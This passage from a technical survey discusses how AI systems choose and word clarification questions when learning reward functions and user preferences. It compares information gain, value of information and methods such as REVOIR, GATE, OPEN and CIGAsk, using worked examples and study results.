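Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. The robot could ask a person to compare movements at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the person could hardly tell the two movements apart.

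Volume removal, a popular selection rule at the time, can produce such questions. It favours queries whose answers are expected to remove the most probability from the candidate reward functions, but it does not distinguish an informative answer from a random one. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing two identical movements is an optimal query under this rule. Expected information gain gives the same query a score of zero, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the software's, and both are one bit.

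In simulations of four tasks, information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than volume removal. The researchers then tested both rules with people: 15 judged simulated driving and object-tossing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three settings. The researchers compared the final behaviour only in driving and tossing, where people preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain queries. Participants had ranked the features beforehand, which may have made their choices more consistent than usual.

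The advantage depends on predicting correctly what people find hard. One safeguard is to let people answer that two options are equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer by assuming a minimum difference that a person can perceive. With the value they used in simulations, a simulated user comparing two equally good movements calls them equal 46% of the time and picks each one 27% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

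An "I don't know" option can help with feature questions too. In a simulation with one true reward function, Basu and colleagues found that letting users skip the feature question raised the learned probability of the correct weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. Surprisingly, the probability fell to 0.003 when the software also tried to predict these skips and chose its queries accordingly. The researchers suspected that the prediction interacted badly with volume removal, their rule for selecting queries. These results support offering the option more than they support any particular way of planning for skips.

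Clarification questions in words can also be unanswerable because the user doesn't have the information they ask for. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) requires a good question to seek information that is missing from the request and that the user actually has. A language model stands in for the user to judge this. "What weight do you put on brevity relative to completeness?" meets the first requirement, but few people have such a number in mind. "Would you accept a summary twice as long if it included the figures?" is about the same tradeoff, and people can answer it by imagining the two summaries.

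### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues combine feature diagnosis with preference queries in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The person reads a sentence naming the feature to concentrate on, then chooses between two robot movements. This makes preference queries more focused, but it tests only part of what a clarification question could do, because the person never answers in their own words.

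The robot starts with demonstrations in which the person has neglected some feature, perhaps the distance to other people. Standard methods use everything they inferred from the demonstrations as the starting point for choosing queries. That starting point can be badly wrong about a neglected feature, and the first few queries then go towards correcting it. Merker and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups, using the variation between demonstrations and a language model's judgement of relevance, and treat each group differently:

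| Group | Example | Starting belief about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | Keep what the demonstrations showed |
| Neglected | Distance to the person | Make it flat, with no value favoured |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Shrink it towards zero |

To make these changes, the software approximates the posterior from the demonstrations with a normal distribution. It keeps the mean and spread for the well-taught weights and discards both for the neglected ones. For the irrelevant weights, it sets the mean to zero and makes the distribution narrower the more confident the language model is. GPT-5.2 judges each feature ten times, and if eight judgements are "irrelevant", the software holds that weight near zero with 80% of the strength typical for a well-taught weight.

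The robot then picks the pair of movements with the highest expected information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected feature, the two movements tend to differ in that feature. Before the comparison, the robot tells the user which feature it is uncertain about, such as distance to the person, and asks the user to focus on it. The software assumes that the user considered only that feature, so the choice changes its estimate of the neglected feature's weight but isn't treated as direct evidence about the other weights.

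The researchers tested the revised starting beliefs in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, giving 20 combinations across the two scenes. Without any explanations, the revised beliefs produced 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four queries in a scene where the person had neglected two features. Shrinking only the irrelevant weights gave a smaller improvement, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

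### What the human study found

Twelve people then used the system in a simulated coffee-carrying task. Each person tried the standard and revised beliefs, both with and without an explanation, and answered ten queries for each of two neglected features. The revised beliefs and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

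The explanation also made the choices easier and their purpose clearer. Average workload ratings fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the explanation did not significantly improve participants' ratings of whether the queries covered the important parts of the task, and participants did not significantly prefer any of the four versions in their final rankings. The revised beliefs improved the learned reward but did not make the queries feel easier or clearer overall. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed small effects.

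The study was also easier than real use in two ways. The neglected feature was always known, so the software could not misidentify it. Participants did not have to work out what they wanted, because the researchers told them the four objectives and showed them movements that scored well. The demonstrations came from a simulated person. The study therefore supports directing people's attention to a known gap, but it did not test whether the robot could find such a gap or learn a participant's own preferences.

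Merker and colleagues also compared the workload ratings with those from their earlier study, in which a different group of 12 people responded to explanations by giving new demonstrations. Choosing between movements was less physically demanding, with an average rating of 3.8 compared with 31.7 for giving demonstrations. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### When directed attention hurts

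In the simulations, explanations could eventually make the reward worse. With one neglected feature, performance with the revised beliefs and an explanation peaked after a few queries and then declined. By then the robot had learned that the feature mattered, but it still wasn't collecting evidence about how to balance that feature against the others.

This happens partly because the software requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than one. Suppose repeated choices about the laptop raise its estimated weight to 0.9. The weight on keeping the cup upright can then be at most 0.44, even if the demonstrations showed that this mattered more. The robot may start to tilt the cup to stay further from the laptop, and it can't learn that this is a bad trade from more choices that concern only the laptop.

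Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention once the neglected feature is better understood, but they have not tested when to do this. A natural next step would be to ask about the tradeoff between two features.

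Explanations without the revised beliefs gave conflicting results. In the simulations, adding them to the standard method made it level off at a lower reward. In the human study, they improved the reward after ten queries. A likely reason is that the simulated person could attend to every feature at once when there was no explanation. Real people find that difficult, so they have more to gain from being told which features to focus on.

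If the software wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards what the demonstrations showed about that feature and resets its average weight to zero. In the coffee scene, this sometimes happened to height above the table. The robot then started with a worse reward than it would have had with the correct groups, and recovered only as new choices replaced the lost evidence. An explanation based on the wrong diagnosis would also lead the user to use those choices on a feature the robot had already learned.

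Classifying a relevant feature as irrelevant could be harder to correct, because a query about a weight held near zero has little expected information gain. If an explanation directs the user's attention to other features, the user's choices can't count as evidence for that feature. Updating the groups as new choices arrive might help, but the researchers leave this to future work. In these experiments, the robot never asked people directly whether its diagnosis was right.

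## Deciding whether to ask at all

Expected information gain can rank questions, but it doesn't settle whether the best one is worth the user's time. That depends on what the model will do with the answer. Value of information is the average improvement in later decisions that an answer is expected to bring:

value of information = average expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

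In both terms, the model takes the action that looks best given the information it has at that point, so an answer has value only if it could change the action.

### An informative answer can be useless

After the two labels in the summary example, "always short" and "always long" each have a probability of 0.25, and "short for emails, long for reports" has 0.5. If the next task is to summarise one email, a short summary is right unless the user always wants long ones, so it has a 0.75 chance of being right.

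The model could first ask whether the right length depends on where the summary is used. As before, answers in words are 90% reliable. A "yes" raises the chance that a short summary is right to 0.95, and a "no" lowers it to 0.55. The model writes a short summary either way, so its average chance of being right stays at 0.75. The question provides 0.531 bits of information but has no value for this task.

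The question "For an email, short or long?" provides only 0.412 bits, but the answer can change what the model does. The user says "short" with probability 0.7, and a short summary then has a 0.96 chance of being right. The user says "long" with probability 0.3, and the model then switches to a long summary, which has a 0.75 chance of being right. The average chance of being right is 0.90, so the value of information is 0.15.

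*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a net value above zero. If the right length is worth 1 point and the penalty for asking is 0.2, the model shouldn't ask anything before summarising a single email.

A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, which ignores how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues compared this with the value-of-information rule in a game that mixed animal guesses worth 1 point with medical diagnoses worth 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the probabilities. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information rule scored 5.01, and the best of the tuned alternatives scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the value-of-information rule scored −0.96,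 although never asking would have scored zero. An accurate calculation would have avoided that loss, so the language model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

Another of their tasks is closer to reward feedback. The agent sees which flights a user picked in five earlier rounds, may ask about the user's preferences, and then predicts which of three new flights the user will choose. The value-of-information rule also did well on this task, but the researchers supplied the questions in advance and scored only that one prediction.

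### Looking further than one question ahead

Now suppose the model will summarise emails and reports equally often. Without asking questions, it writes short summaries of emails and long ones of reports, and is right 75% of the time. Asking the question about context leaves this at 75%, and so does asking "Do you generally prefer short summaries?", because neither answer on its own would change the length the model picks for emails or reports.

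The two questions are worth much more together. If the user says that length depends on context, the model keeps its current policy and is right 95% of the time. If the user says it doesn't, the model asks the general question and uses the preferred length for everything, which is right 86% of the time. Both answers to the context question are equally likely, so average accuracy rises to 90.5%, and the model asks 1.5 questions on average. The calculation assumes that errors in the two answers are independent, but a user who misunderstood the first question might well misunderstand the second.

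A model that looks only one question ahead would give each of these questions a value of zero and ask neither. But it would ask "For an email, short or long?" if that were also on the list, since this question alone raises accuracy to 82.5%. Following it with the same question about reports also raises accuracy to 90.5%, but the model then always has to ask two questions. So looking one question ahead can work reasonably well if some of the candidate questions are about specific decisions.

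*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in agents that make plans with some facts missing. In one task, an agent plans shared rides for two vehicles, and a person knows that each ride has a 25-minute limit. Learning the limit makes no difference to an agent that knows only the written records. But if the agent has learned every missing fact except the limit, even its safest plan could be 14% worse than the best one. This measure uses the worst case, whereas value of information uses the average, but both depend on what else the agent knows.

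The researchers paired some facts that affected the best plan with similar facts that did not. In the ride task, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but the other vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not. Across 43 tasks, four language models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar ones that didn't. Models that ask without calculating the value of an answer may therefore ask many of their questions about details that won't affect the result.

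### What a question costs the user

To subtract a penalty for asking a question, a designer has to express the user's effort in the same units as the result. In the summary example, a penalty of 0.2 means the user would put up with one wrong summary to avoid five questions. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, which they describe as a simplification.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize questions according to how much effort they require from the user. A question takes little effort if the user already has the answer in mind, more if the user thinks about it and can't answer, and most if the user has to look something up. The training penalties are 0.1 for a question the user can't answer and 0.5 for one that requires research. They also count a wrong solution as high effort if the agent never asked about a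 vague request, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake.

In a study with 33 people who had programming experience, the agent trained this way asked questions in 98% of sessions. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, and rated the agent higher overall than the same model before training (3.75 versus 3.45). Some complained that its questions were too many or too generic. People may accept frequent questions if they can see why each one matters.

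In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) point out that a question during a long task also delays the work and makes the person switch attention. They removed details from software and office tasks, then ran agents on the incomplete versions. Some missing details always caused failure, some caused it occasionally, and some made no difference. When they described the user as easily available, agents asked more questions but made no more progress. A question about reward feedback can require less switching if it comes straight after the label, while the person still remembers both options.

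### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a language model for every part of the calculation. Their method, REVOIR, handles unclear requests, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. For questions like this, it works as follows:

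1. The language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means, each as a sentence.
2. It scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. It drafts the reply it would give now and scores that reply under each hypothesis. The weighted average is the expected result of acting.
4. It writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under every hypothesis, updates the weights, drafts a new reply and scores that reply in the same way.
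5. It subtracts costs. The user sets a word limit for messages they read and another for messages they write. A message within its limit is free, and the cost then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit.
6. It asks the best question if the expected result is higher than for acting now. Otherwise it replies.

REVOIR repeats this process after each answer, for up to ten questions. It applies no penalty to a short question with a short answer, so it may ask one even if the predicted improvement is small.

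Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer can't lower an agent's expected result if the agent updates its probabilities correctly and can still take the same actions, because it can always do what it would have done without the answer. REVOIR's weights are a language model's judgements, so the proof doesn't guarantee that REVOIR's questions will help.

### Results on ambiguous questions

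The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. A simulated user knew the intended meaning and answered the agent's questions, and another language model scored the final reply from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, replying immediately scored 0.495. REVOIR's scores ranged from 0.537 with 1.9 questions to 0.553 with 5.6 questions, depending on the word limits. A version that instead maximised information gain never scored above 0.540, even though it asked up to nine questions.

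These are modest gains. An agent that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so REVOIR closed less than half of the gap to that score. With this small model, REVOIR had little advantage over an ordinary prompted agent, which scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. The advantage was clearer with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, where prompted agents asked very few questions and scored lower than REVOIR.

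The prompted agents did not ask more questions when they reasoned more. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its replies did not consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to compose a reply rather than to decide whether they needed more information. All three models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

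Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often avoided the choice by covering several meanings in one reply. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from five versions of the story. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, these direct replies scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. If the user doesn't mind the extra reading, covering every likely meaning can be better than asking.

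### Results on household preferences

The second test used the ADAPT benchmark (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), in which an agent prepares breakfast for one of 16 invented users in a simulated kitchen described in text. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. A language model answers the agent's questions on the user's behalf, and handwritten code checks which preferences the agent has satisfied.

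Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions, with a method called Reflection-DPO. A teacher model with access to the user's preferences chooses an action at each step. The student model then generates a question that might have helped it predict that action. If the answer raises the student's probability of the teacher's action by enough, the question is added to the training data.

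| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Agent told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

When given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO. The 56% is the fairer result because the 59% came from familiar users, whose true preferences were among the examples. For those users, REVOIR only had to work out which profile applied.

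The results also depended heavily on how REVOIR represented its hypotheses. The versions in the table estimate a separate probability for each preference. When each hypothesis was a complete list of preferences and REVOIR had no examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary prompted model. Calculating the value of a question helps little if the hypotheses are poor. For reward feedback, this suggests estimating a separate probability for each feature where possible.

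### When later correction is enough

If the user can easily correct a mistake, acting can be an easier way for them to show what they want than answering a question. In the email example, the user would have to answer a question every time, but they only have to correct the summary 25% of the time. If answering and correcting each take away 0.2 points, asking first loses 0.2 points every time, while acting first loses an average of 0.05.

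More generally, asking about the email length reduces the chance of a mistake by 0.15. The most that the question should cost is therefore 0.15 times the average cost of a mistake:

| What happens to a wrong summary | Average cost of a mistake | Most a question should cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user always notices and corrects it | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| The user notices half the time | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| It goes out before anyone can correct it | 1.0 | 0.15 |

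The table assumes that an uncorrected mistake loses only the 1 point for a right summary. If an irreversible mistake, such as deleting a file the user needed, does further harm, asking can be worthwhile even with a larger penalty for the question.

REVOIR can make this comparison by simulating the user's corrections as well as their answers. On CondAmbigQA, it asked about half as many questions when the user could correct its reply. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B at three of the seven word limits:

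| Word limits (agent, user) | Questions without corrections | Questions with corrections | Corrections | Questions plus corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 200, 100 | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 |
| 400, 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

Total interruptions fell at every limit except the smallest, where they rose slightly. The replies also scored a little higher with corrections, at 0.562–0.569.

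To save computation, REVOIR assumes that the chance of a correction is one minus the largest weight. This estimate is too high when several hypotheses call for the same action. In the email example, it would predict a correction half the time, although a short summary is wrong only a quarter of the time.

The simulated user checked every reply against the intended meaning, but people may miss mistakes. When nine people reviewed some of the conversations, they accepted ten replies that the simulated user had rejected. Several of these replies seemed satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. An agent that relies on users to correct it would leave such errors in place.

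People who reject a result may not explain what is wrong with it. In 79 sessions with 19 people, Tang and colleagues found that 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. Up to two rounds of revision still reduced the share of unworkable plans from 33% to 8%, so correcting a plan afterward often worked, though it could take more than one attempt.

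### When the answer will shape a reward function

REVOIR uses an answer to improve one reply or one meal. A reward function may score thousands of later behaviours, so a good answer can bring a much larger benefit for the same user effort. Suppose the model in the example will write 100 summaries, half of emails and half of reports. Asking the context question, then the general question if needed, raises accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. On average, that means 15.5 more correct summaries for 1.5 questions, which carry a total penalty of 0.3 points.

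Some of that benefit may come without asking. If the user's ordinary feedback would have fixed the reward function after ten summaries anyway, the questions prevent only about 1.6 mistakes. When the system keeps learning from the same user, a question's value depends on how much sooner it makes the reward function accurate. If a developer instead collects labels once and then trains a model for other people, there may be no later feedback to correct the error, so the case for asking is stronger.

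Corrections are also less useful for learning a reward function than for completing a single task. If the user shortens an email summary, that summary is now right, but the correction is consistent with both "always short" and "short for emails, long for reports". The model may still need to ask how far the preference extends.

Overestimating the reliability of a user's answers also causes repeated mistakes. Suppose the answers are only 60% reliable, but the software assumes 90%. Asking the context and general questions then lowers accuracy from 75% to 68%, which means seven more wrong summaries per 100. Asking is safe only if the software estimates reliability realistically, and this matters more as more decisions depend on the answers.

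Designers also have to predict which behaviours the reward function will score. In the example, this means estimating the shares of emails and reports. Prediction is harder when a system trains on the reward function, because training can move the system towards unusual behaviours that score too highly. So a question about a feature that hardly varies in today's summaries could prevent a serious error later.

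For this purpose, REVOIR would have to estimate how the system would behave after training on the reward function updated with each possible answer, rather than just draft one reply per answer. Running the full training for every possible answer would take too much computation. A faster approximation would be to generate many summaries, pick the one that each candidate reward function scores highest, and check how it scores under the others. If one summary scores well under all the candidates, even after an extensive search for high scores, there is little reason to ask.

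## Getting the language model to write the question

Language models rarely ask questions unless told to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that reward feedback may be partly responsible. Annotators usually compare single replies, so they don't see how a question would improve the next reply, and they may prefer a complete answer even if it rests on a guess.

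Telling the model to ask when something is unclear isn't enough. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a simulated user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, which a table listed for both 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to clarify asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model trained to clarify asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

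### A procedure

The procedure below makes the model compare explanations of the feedback before it sends the user anything. Most of its parts come from systems that handle unclear requests. Using the full sequence for reward feedback is a suggestion, and no experiment described here tests it as a whole.

1. **Supply the evidence.** Give the model both behaviours in full, the label, any comment, and the earlier labels with the behaviours they refer to. Include earlier questions and their answers.
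2. **List rival explanations.** Ask for at least four, including a slip, a preference that depends on context, and a feature that the reward model lacks.
3. **Draft several questions.** Ask for about five in different formats, without choosing between them yet.
4. **Predict the answers.** For each question, have the model answer as a user for whom one explanation is true, then repeat this for the others. Let it reply that the user couldn't answer.
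5. **Discard questions that don't separate the explanations.** If the predicted answer is the same every time, the question is useless. Choose among the rest by expected information gain or value of information.
6. **Check the wording.** Add "no preference" and "it depends" where they make sense, and send one question.

Zhang and colleagues used something close to step 4 to build training data. They gave GPT-4 an ambiguous question and its possible answers. GPT-4 wrote a clarification question and predicted how a user with each answer in mind would reply.

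Step 2 is probably the weakest. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models a planning problem and the plan a person expected, then told them to name all the person's goals, including unstated ones. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model, found 44–75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. Models also invented goals, and Mistral-Small-24B did so in 82% of its answers on one type of problem. A list of explanations may therefore miss the true one, which is a good reason to keep an open question among the drafts.

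### The procedure on the summary example

The user chose the short summary for the email and the long one for the report. Suppose that only the long report summary included the figures. The model lists four explanations:

- **A:** the user always wants short summaries, and the report choice was a slip.
- **B:** the user always wants long summaries, and the email choice was a slip.
- **C:** the right length depends on what the summary is for.
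- **D:** the user wants short summaries, but cares more about having the figures.

It then drafts five questions and predicts the answers:

| Draft question | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you say more about what you want?" | "A useful summary" | "A useful summary" | "A useful summary" | "A useful summary" |
| "Do you like summaries to be clear?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Should the length depend on what the summary is for?" | No | No | Yes | No |
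| "Did you mean to pick the long summary for the report?" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "If the short report summary had included the figures, which would you have picked?" | Short | Long | Long | Short |

The model discards the first two questions. If the four explanations are equally likely and the user answers correctly, the question about figures provides 1 bit of information and each of the other two provides 0.81 bits, so the model should ask about the figures first. If the user says "short", asking whether they meant to pick the long summary would separate A from D. If they say "long", the question about purpose would separate B from C.

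### Checking the wording

A question can separate the explanations and still be hard to answer or push the user towards one of them. These drafts each have a fault that a model can check for:

| Bad question | Fault | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| "You picked the long one because reports need detail, right?" | It suggests its own answer | "What made the long summary better for the report?" |
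| "Should emails be short, and do reports need figures?" | It asks two things at once | "Would a short report summary be good enough if it included the figures?" |
| "Is your brevity preference conditional on document genre?" | It uses jargon | "Should the length depend on what the summary is for?" |
| "Does the purpose affect the length? I'll assume it does." | The model answers for the user | "Does the purpose affect the length?" |
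| "So the length depends on the purpose. Is that what you mean?" (after the user has said so) | It asks the user to repeat an answer | No question |

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent the second and third faults by prompting GPT-4 to keep questions "bite-sized", avoid asking for too much at once and explain any jargon. The fourth fault appeared in experiments with CIGAsk, the training method from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. Some models wrote a question and a plausible answer together, and others restated the request without asking anything.

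Repetition is harder to catch because each question may look reasonable by itself. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, found that models asked users to confirm things the models had already inferred correctly. The models also split settled points into ever finer questions, or asked about them again in different words. The wording check therefore needs the whole history of questions and answers as well as the new draft.

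### Open questions, fixed answers and test cases

The same uncertainty can lead to questions in several formats, which the table compares for the summary example. The last column covers only the risk from the question's format, not how far people actually follow such suggestions.

| Format | Example | Effort | Information | Risk of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What made the long summary better for the report?" | The user has to find and write a reason | Can reveal a reason nobody listed, but someone has to interpret it | Low, though it assumes there was a reason |
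| Yes/no question | "Should the length depend on what the summary is for?" | Low | At most 1 bit, unless the user adds something | High, because it names one explanation |
| Forced choice | "Was it the length, the figures or the layout?" | Rises with the number of options | Up to 1.58 bits with three options | Moderate, because the true reason may be missing |
| Concrete test case | "Here is a short report summary with the figures. Is it better than the long one?" | The user has to read the new summary | At most 1 bit, but tests an actual judgement | Low for the reason, though the model chooses the case |

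Li and colleagues compared three of these formats in a framework called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They had GPT-4 learn people's preferences by asking open questions, asking yes/no questions, or inventing test cases for participants to judge. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead. The experiments covered which online articles a person would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which strings look like valid email addresses.

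The 388 participants, most of them recruited online, each had up to five minutes. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had written. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual judgement, and how quickly that probability rose.

No format was best in all three domains. Yes/no questions beat written descriptions in each, although the moral domain had too few participants to rule out chance. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where GATE significantly outperformed having people label existing articles. For email addresses, test cases were the only format that significantly improved on asking nothing.

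The email results suggest why test cases can help. Written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse than no information, though this could have been chance. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People may state a rule that they don't follow when judging a specific case, and test cases show those judgements directly. Participants also tended to find test cases and yes/no questions less mentally demanding than writing a description.

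GATE started without any labels, so its experiments don't show how well these questions uncover the reason for a choice someone has already made. After an unclear label, an open question seems most useful when none of the listed explanations is convincing. A test case seems better when the model has a specific explanation to check, such as the missing figures.

### Letting people say "it depends"

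People sometimes reject the answers a question offers. When GPT-4 asked a GATE participant whether they enjoyed articles about science and technology, the participant replied "Sometimes". A form with only "yes" and "no" buttons could not have recorded that reply.

In the earlier calculation, "Do you generally prefer short summaries?" provided only 0.266 bits because it had no good answer for a user whose preference depended on the document. Suppose the model adds "it depends" as a third answer. If users still answer correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are split equally between the other two options, the question provides 0.954 bits, which is more than the 0.531 bits from asking directly about context.

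This gain shrinks if users choose "it depends" to avoid deciding. Suppose users with a fixed preference choose "it depends" 30% of the time and the wrong fixed preference 5% of the time. The question then provides 0.516 bits, still nearly twice as much as the version without the option. A follow-up box labeled "On what?" can separate a real condition from a vague reply, and the condition a user names may be the feature that the reward model lacks.

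"No preference" and "I'm not sure" should be separate answers, because the first works like a tie label and the second means that the user can't tell. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) used a simulated user with a written profile and recorded "No Preference" whenever the profile did not contain the answer. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a real user can have a preference that no profile records.

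### Letting a formal method pick the query

GATE's prompt asks GPT-4 for the most informative question, but nothing in the method calculates which question that is. OPEN adds the calculation. In the version tested by Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, it works as follows for news articles:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
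2. The software gives each feature's weight a starting distribution, with a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It builds pairs of options in which each option has two of the features, and selects the pair with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The user picks one, and the software updates the weights with the Bradley–Terry model.

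About 40 people used each version of the system for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN learned to predict these choices better and faster than a version in which GPT-4 picked the comparisons itself. Predictions were much worse when participants had to interpret the features without GPT-4's wording, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

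The Bradley–Terry model also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did from the same OPEN questions and answers. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons, but the complete OPEN system did better than both. Handa and colleagues suggest combining open questions with Bradley–Terry predictions, which their version could not do.

Some participants complained that GPT-4's open questions were repetitive, and one felt that the chatbot had "its own 'agenda'". People who answered comparisons picked by GPT-4 thought the comparisons covered their preferences well until they saw the test articles, so a designer should not judge questions only by asking users whether they seemed thorough.

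OPEN keeps the same ten features, so it can't discover that the user cares about something else. For unclear reward feedback, a model could first ask an open question to find the missing feature, then use a method like OPEN to estimate its weight. Like GATE, OPEN dates from the GPT-4 period and learns preferences from scratch. Researchers have since mostly tried to train models to ask better questions, and have measured whether newer models still have the same faults.

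### Training a model to ask

The four training methods below all learned from profiles or requests, with simulated users. None was trained or tested on reward feedback.

Montazeralghaem and colleagues train a model to ask for missing facts. First, a language model writes a profile of a person's taste in films from that person's ratings. A larger model orders the facts in the profile by how general they are and writes a question for each. The software then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. At each step, the smaller model receives the remaining facts and learns to produce the question whose answer was just deleted.

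The trained model, a version of Gemma with seven billion parameters, asked a simulated user up to ten questions and built a profile from the answers. Training raised the profile's overlap in wording with the true profile from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, two standard measures. The model learned to ask about genre and era before directors or special effects. The test did not measure whether the new profiles led to better film recommendations.

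In the study, including earlier questions with the answers helped the trained model avoid repetition and improved its results. The untrained model also repeated itself less, but its new questions were poor and its results got worse. Checking what a new question would achieve is therefore still necessary when step 1 of the procedure includes earlier questions.

Zhang and colleagues judge a clarification question by the conversation that follows. For each ambiguous factual question, they simulate several users with different answers in mind. Each user replies to the model's clarification question, and the model then answers the factual one. The researchers train the model to ask the clarification question that leads to the right answer for the most users, or to answer directly if that works equally well.

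They compared judging questions by their outcomes with using a standard reward model, which scored the questions without access to what followed. Judging by outcomes raised the final F1 score, which measures how well the model's answers match the correct set, by 4.4 to 5.6 points out of 100 across three small language models. With Llama 3, the score rose from 30.9 to 36.5.

These gains may overstate how much ambiguity the questions resolved. The simulated user knew the target answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, a reply could still hint at it. Scores also rose for unambiguous questions, where there should have been little to clarify. Llama 2 scored 38.3 on these with outcome-based training and 25.4 when it answered directly.

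STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on its own conversations with simulated users who have different personas. It selects conversations in which the model's questions draw out answers that make a good final response more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar scoring rule within their own method. With the three models, the method scored 27.2, 35.9 and 31.5 using this rule, and 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 when it instead checked whether the final answers were right. This compares only the scoring rules, on factual questions, so it does not test STaR-GATE directly.

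CIGAsk scores each clarification question by how much the reply raises a fixed reference model's confidence in the correct answer:

reward for the question = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is about 1.1 before scaling, using natural logarithms. If the user only repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. A second reward is used to train the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

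The trained model reached an F1 score of 0.795 on 1,952 questions about financial tables, compared with 0.683 for a model trained the same way without these two rewards. Removing only the reward for informative replies lowered the score to 0.744. Replacing the fixed reference model as judge with the model being trained, so that it judged its own questions, lowered the score to 0.607. These figures come from single training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

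The model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of its questions would be about clear requests. That could be too many for reward feedback, where each question interrupts someone giving labels.

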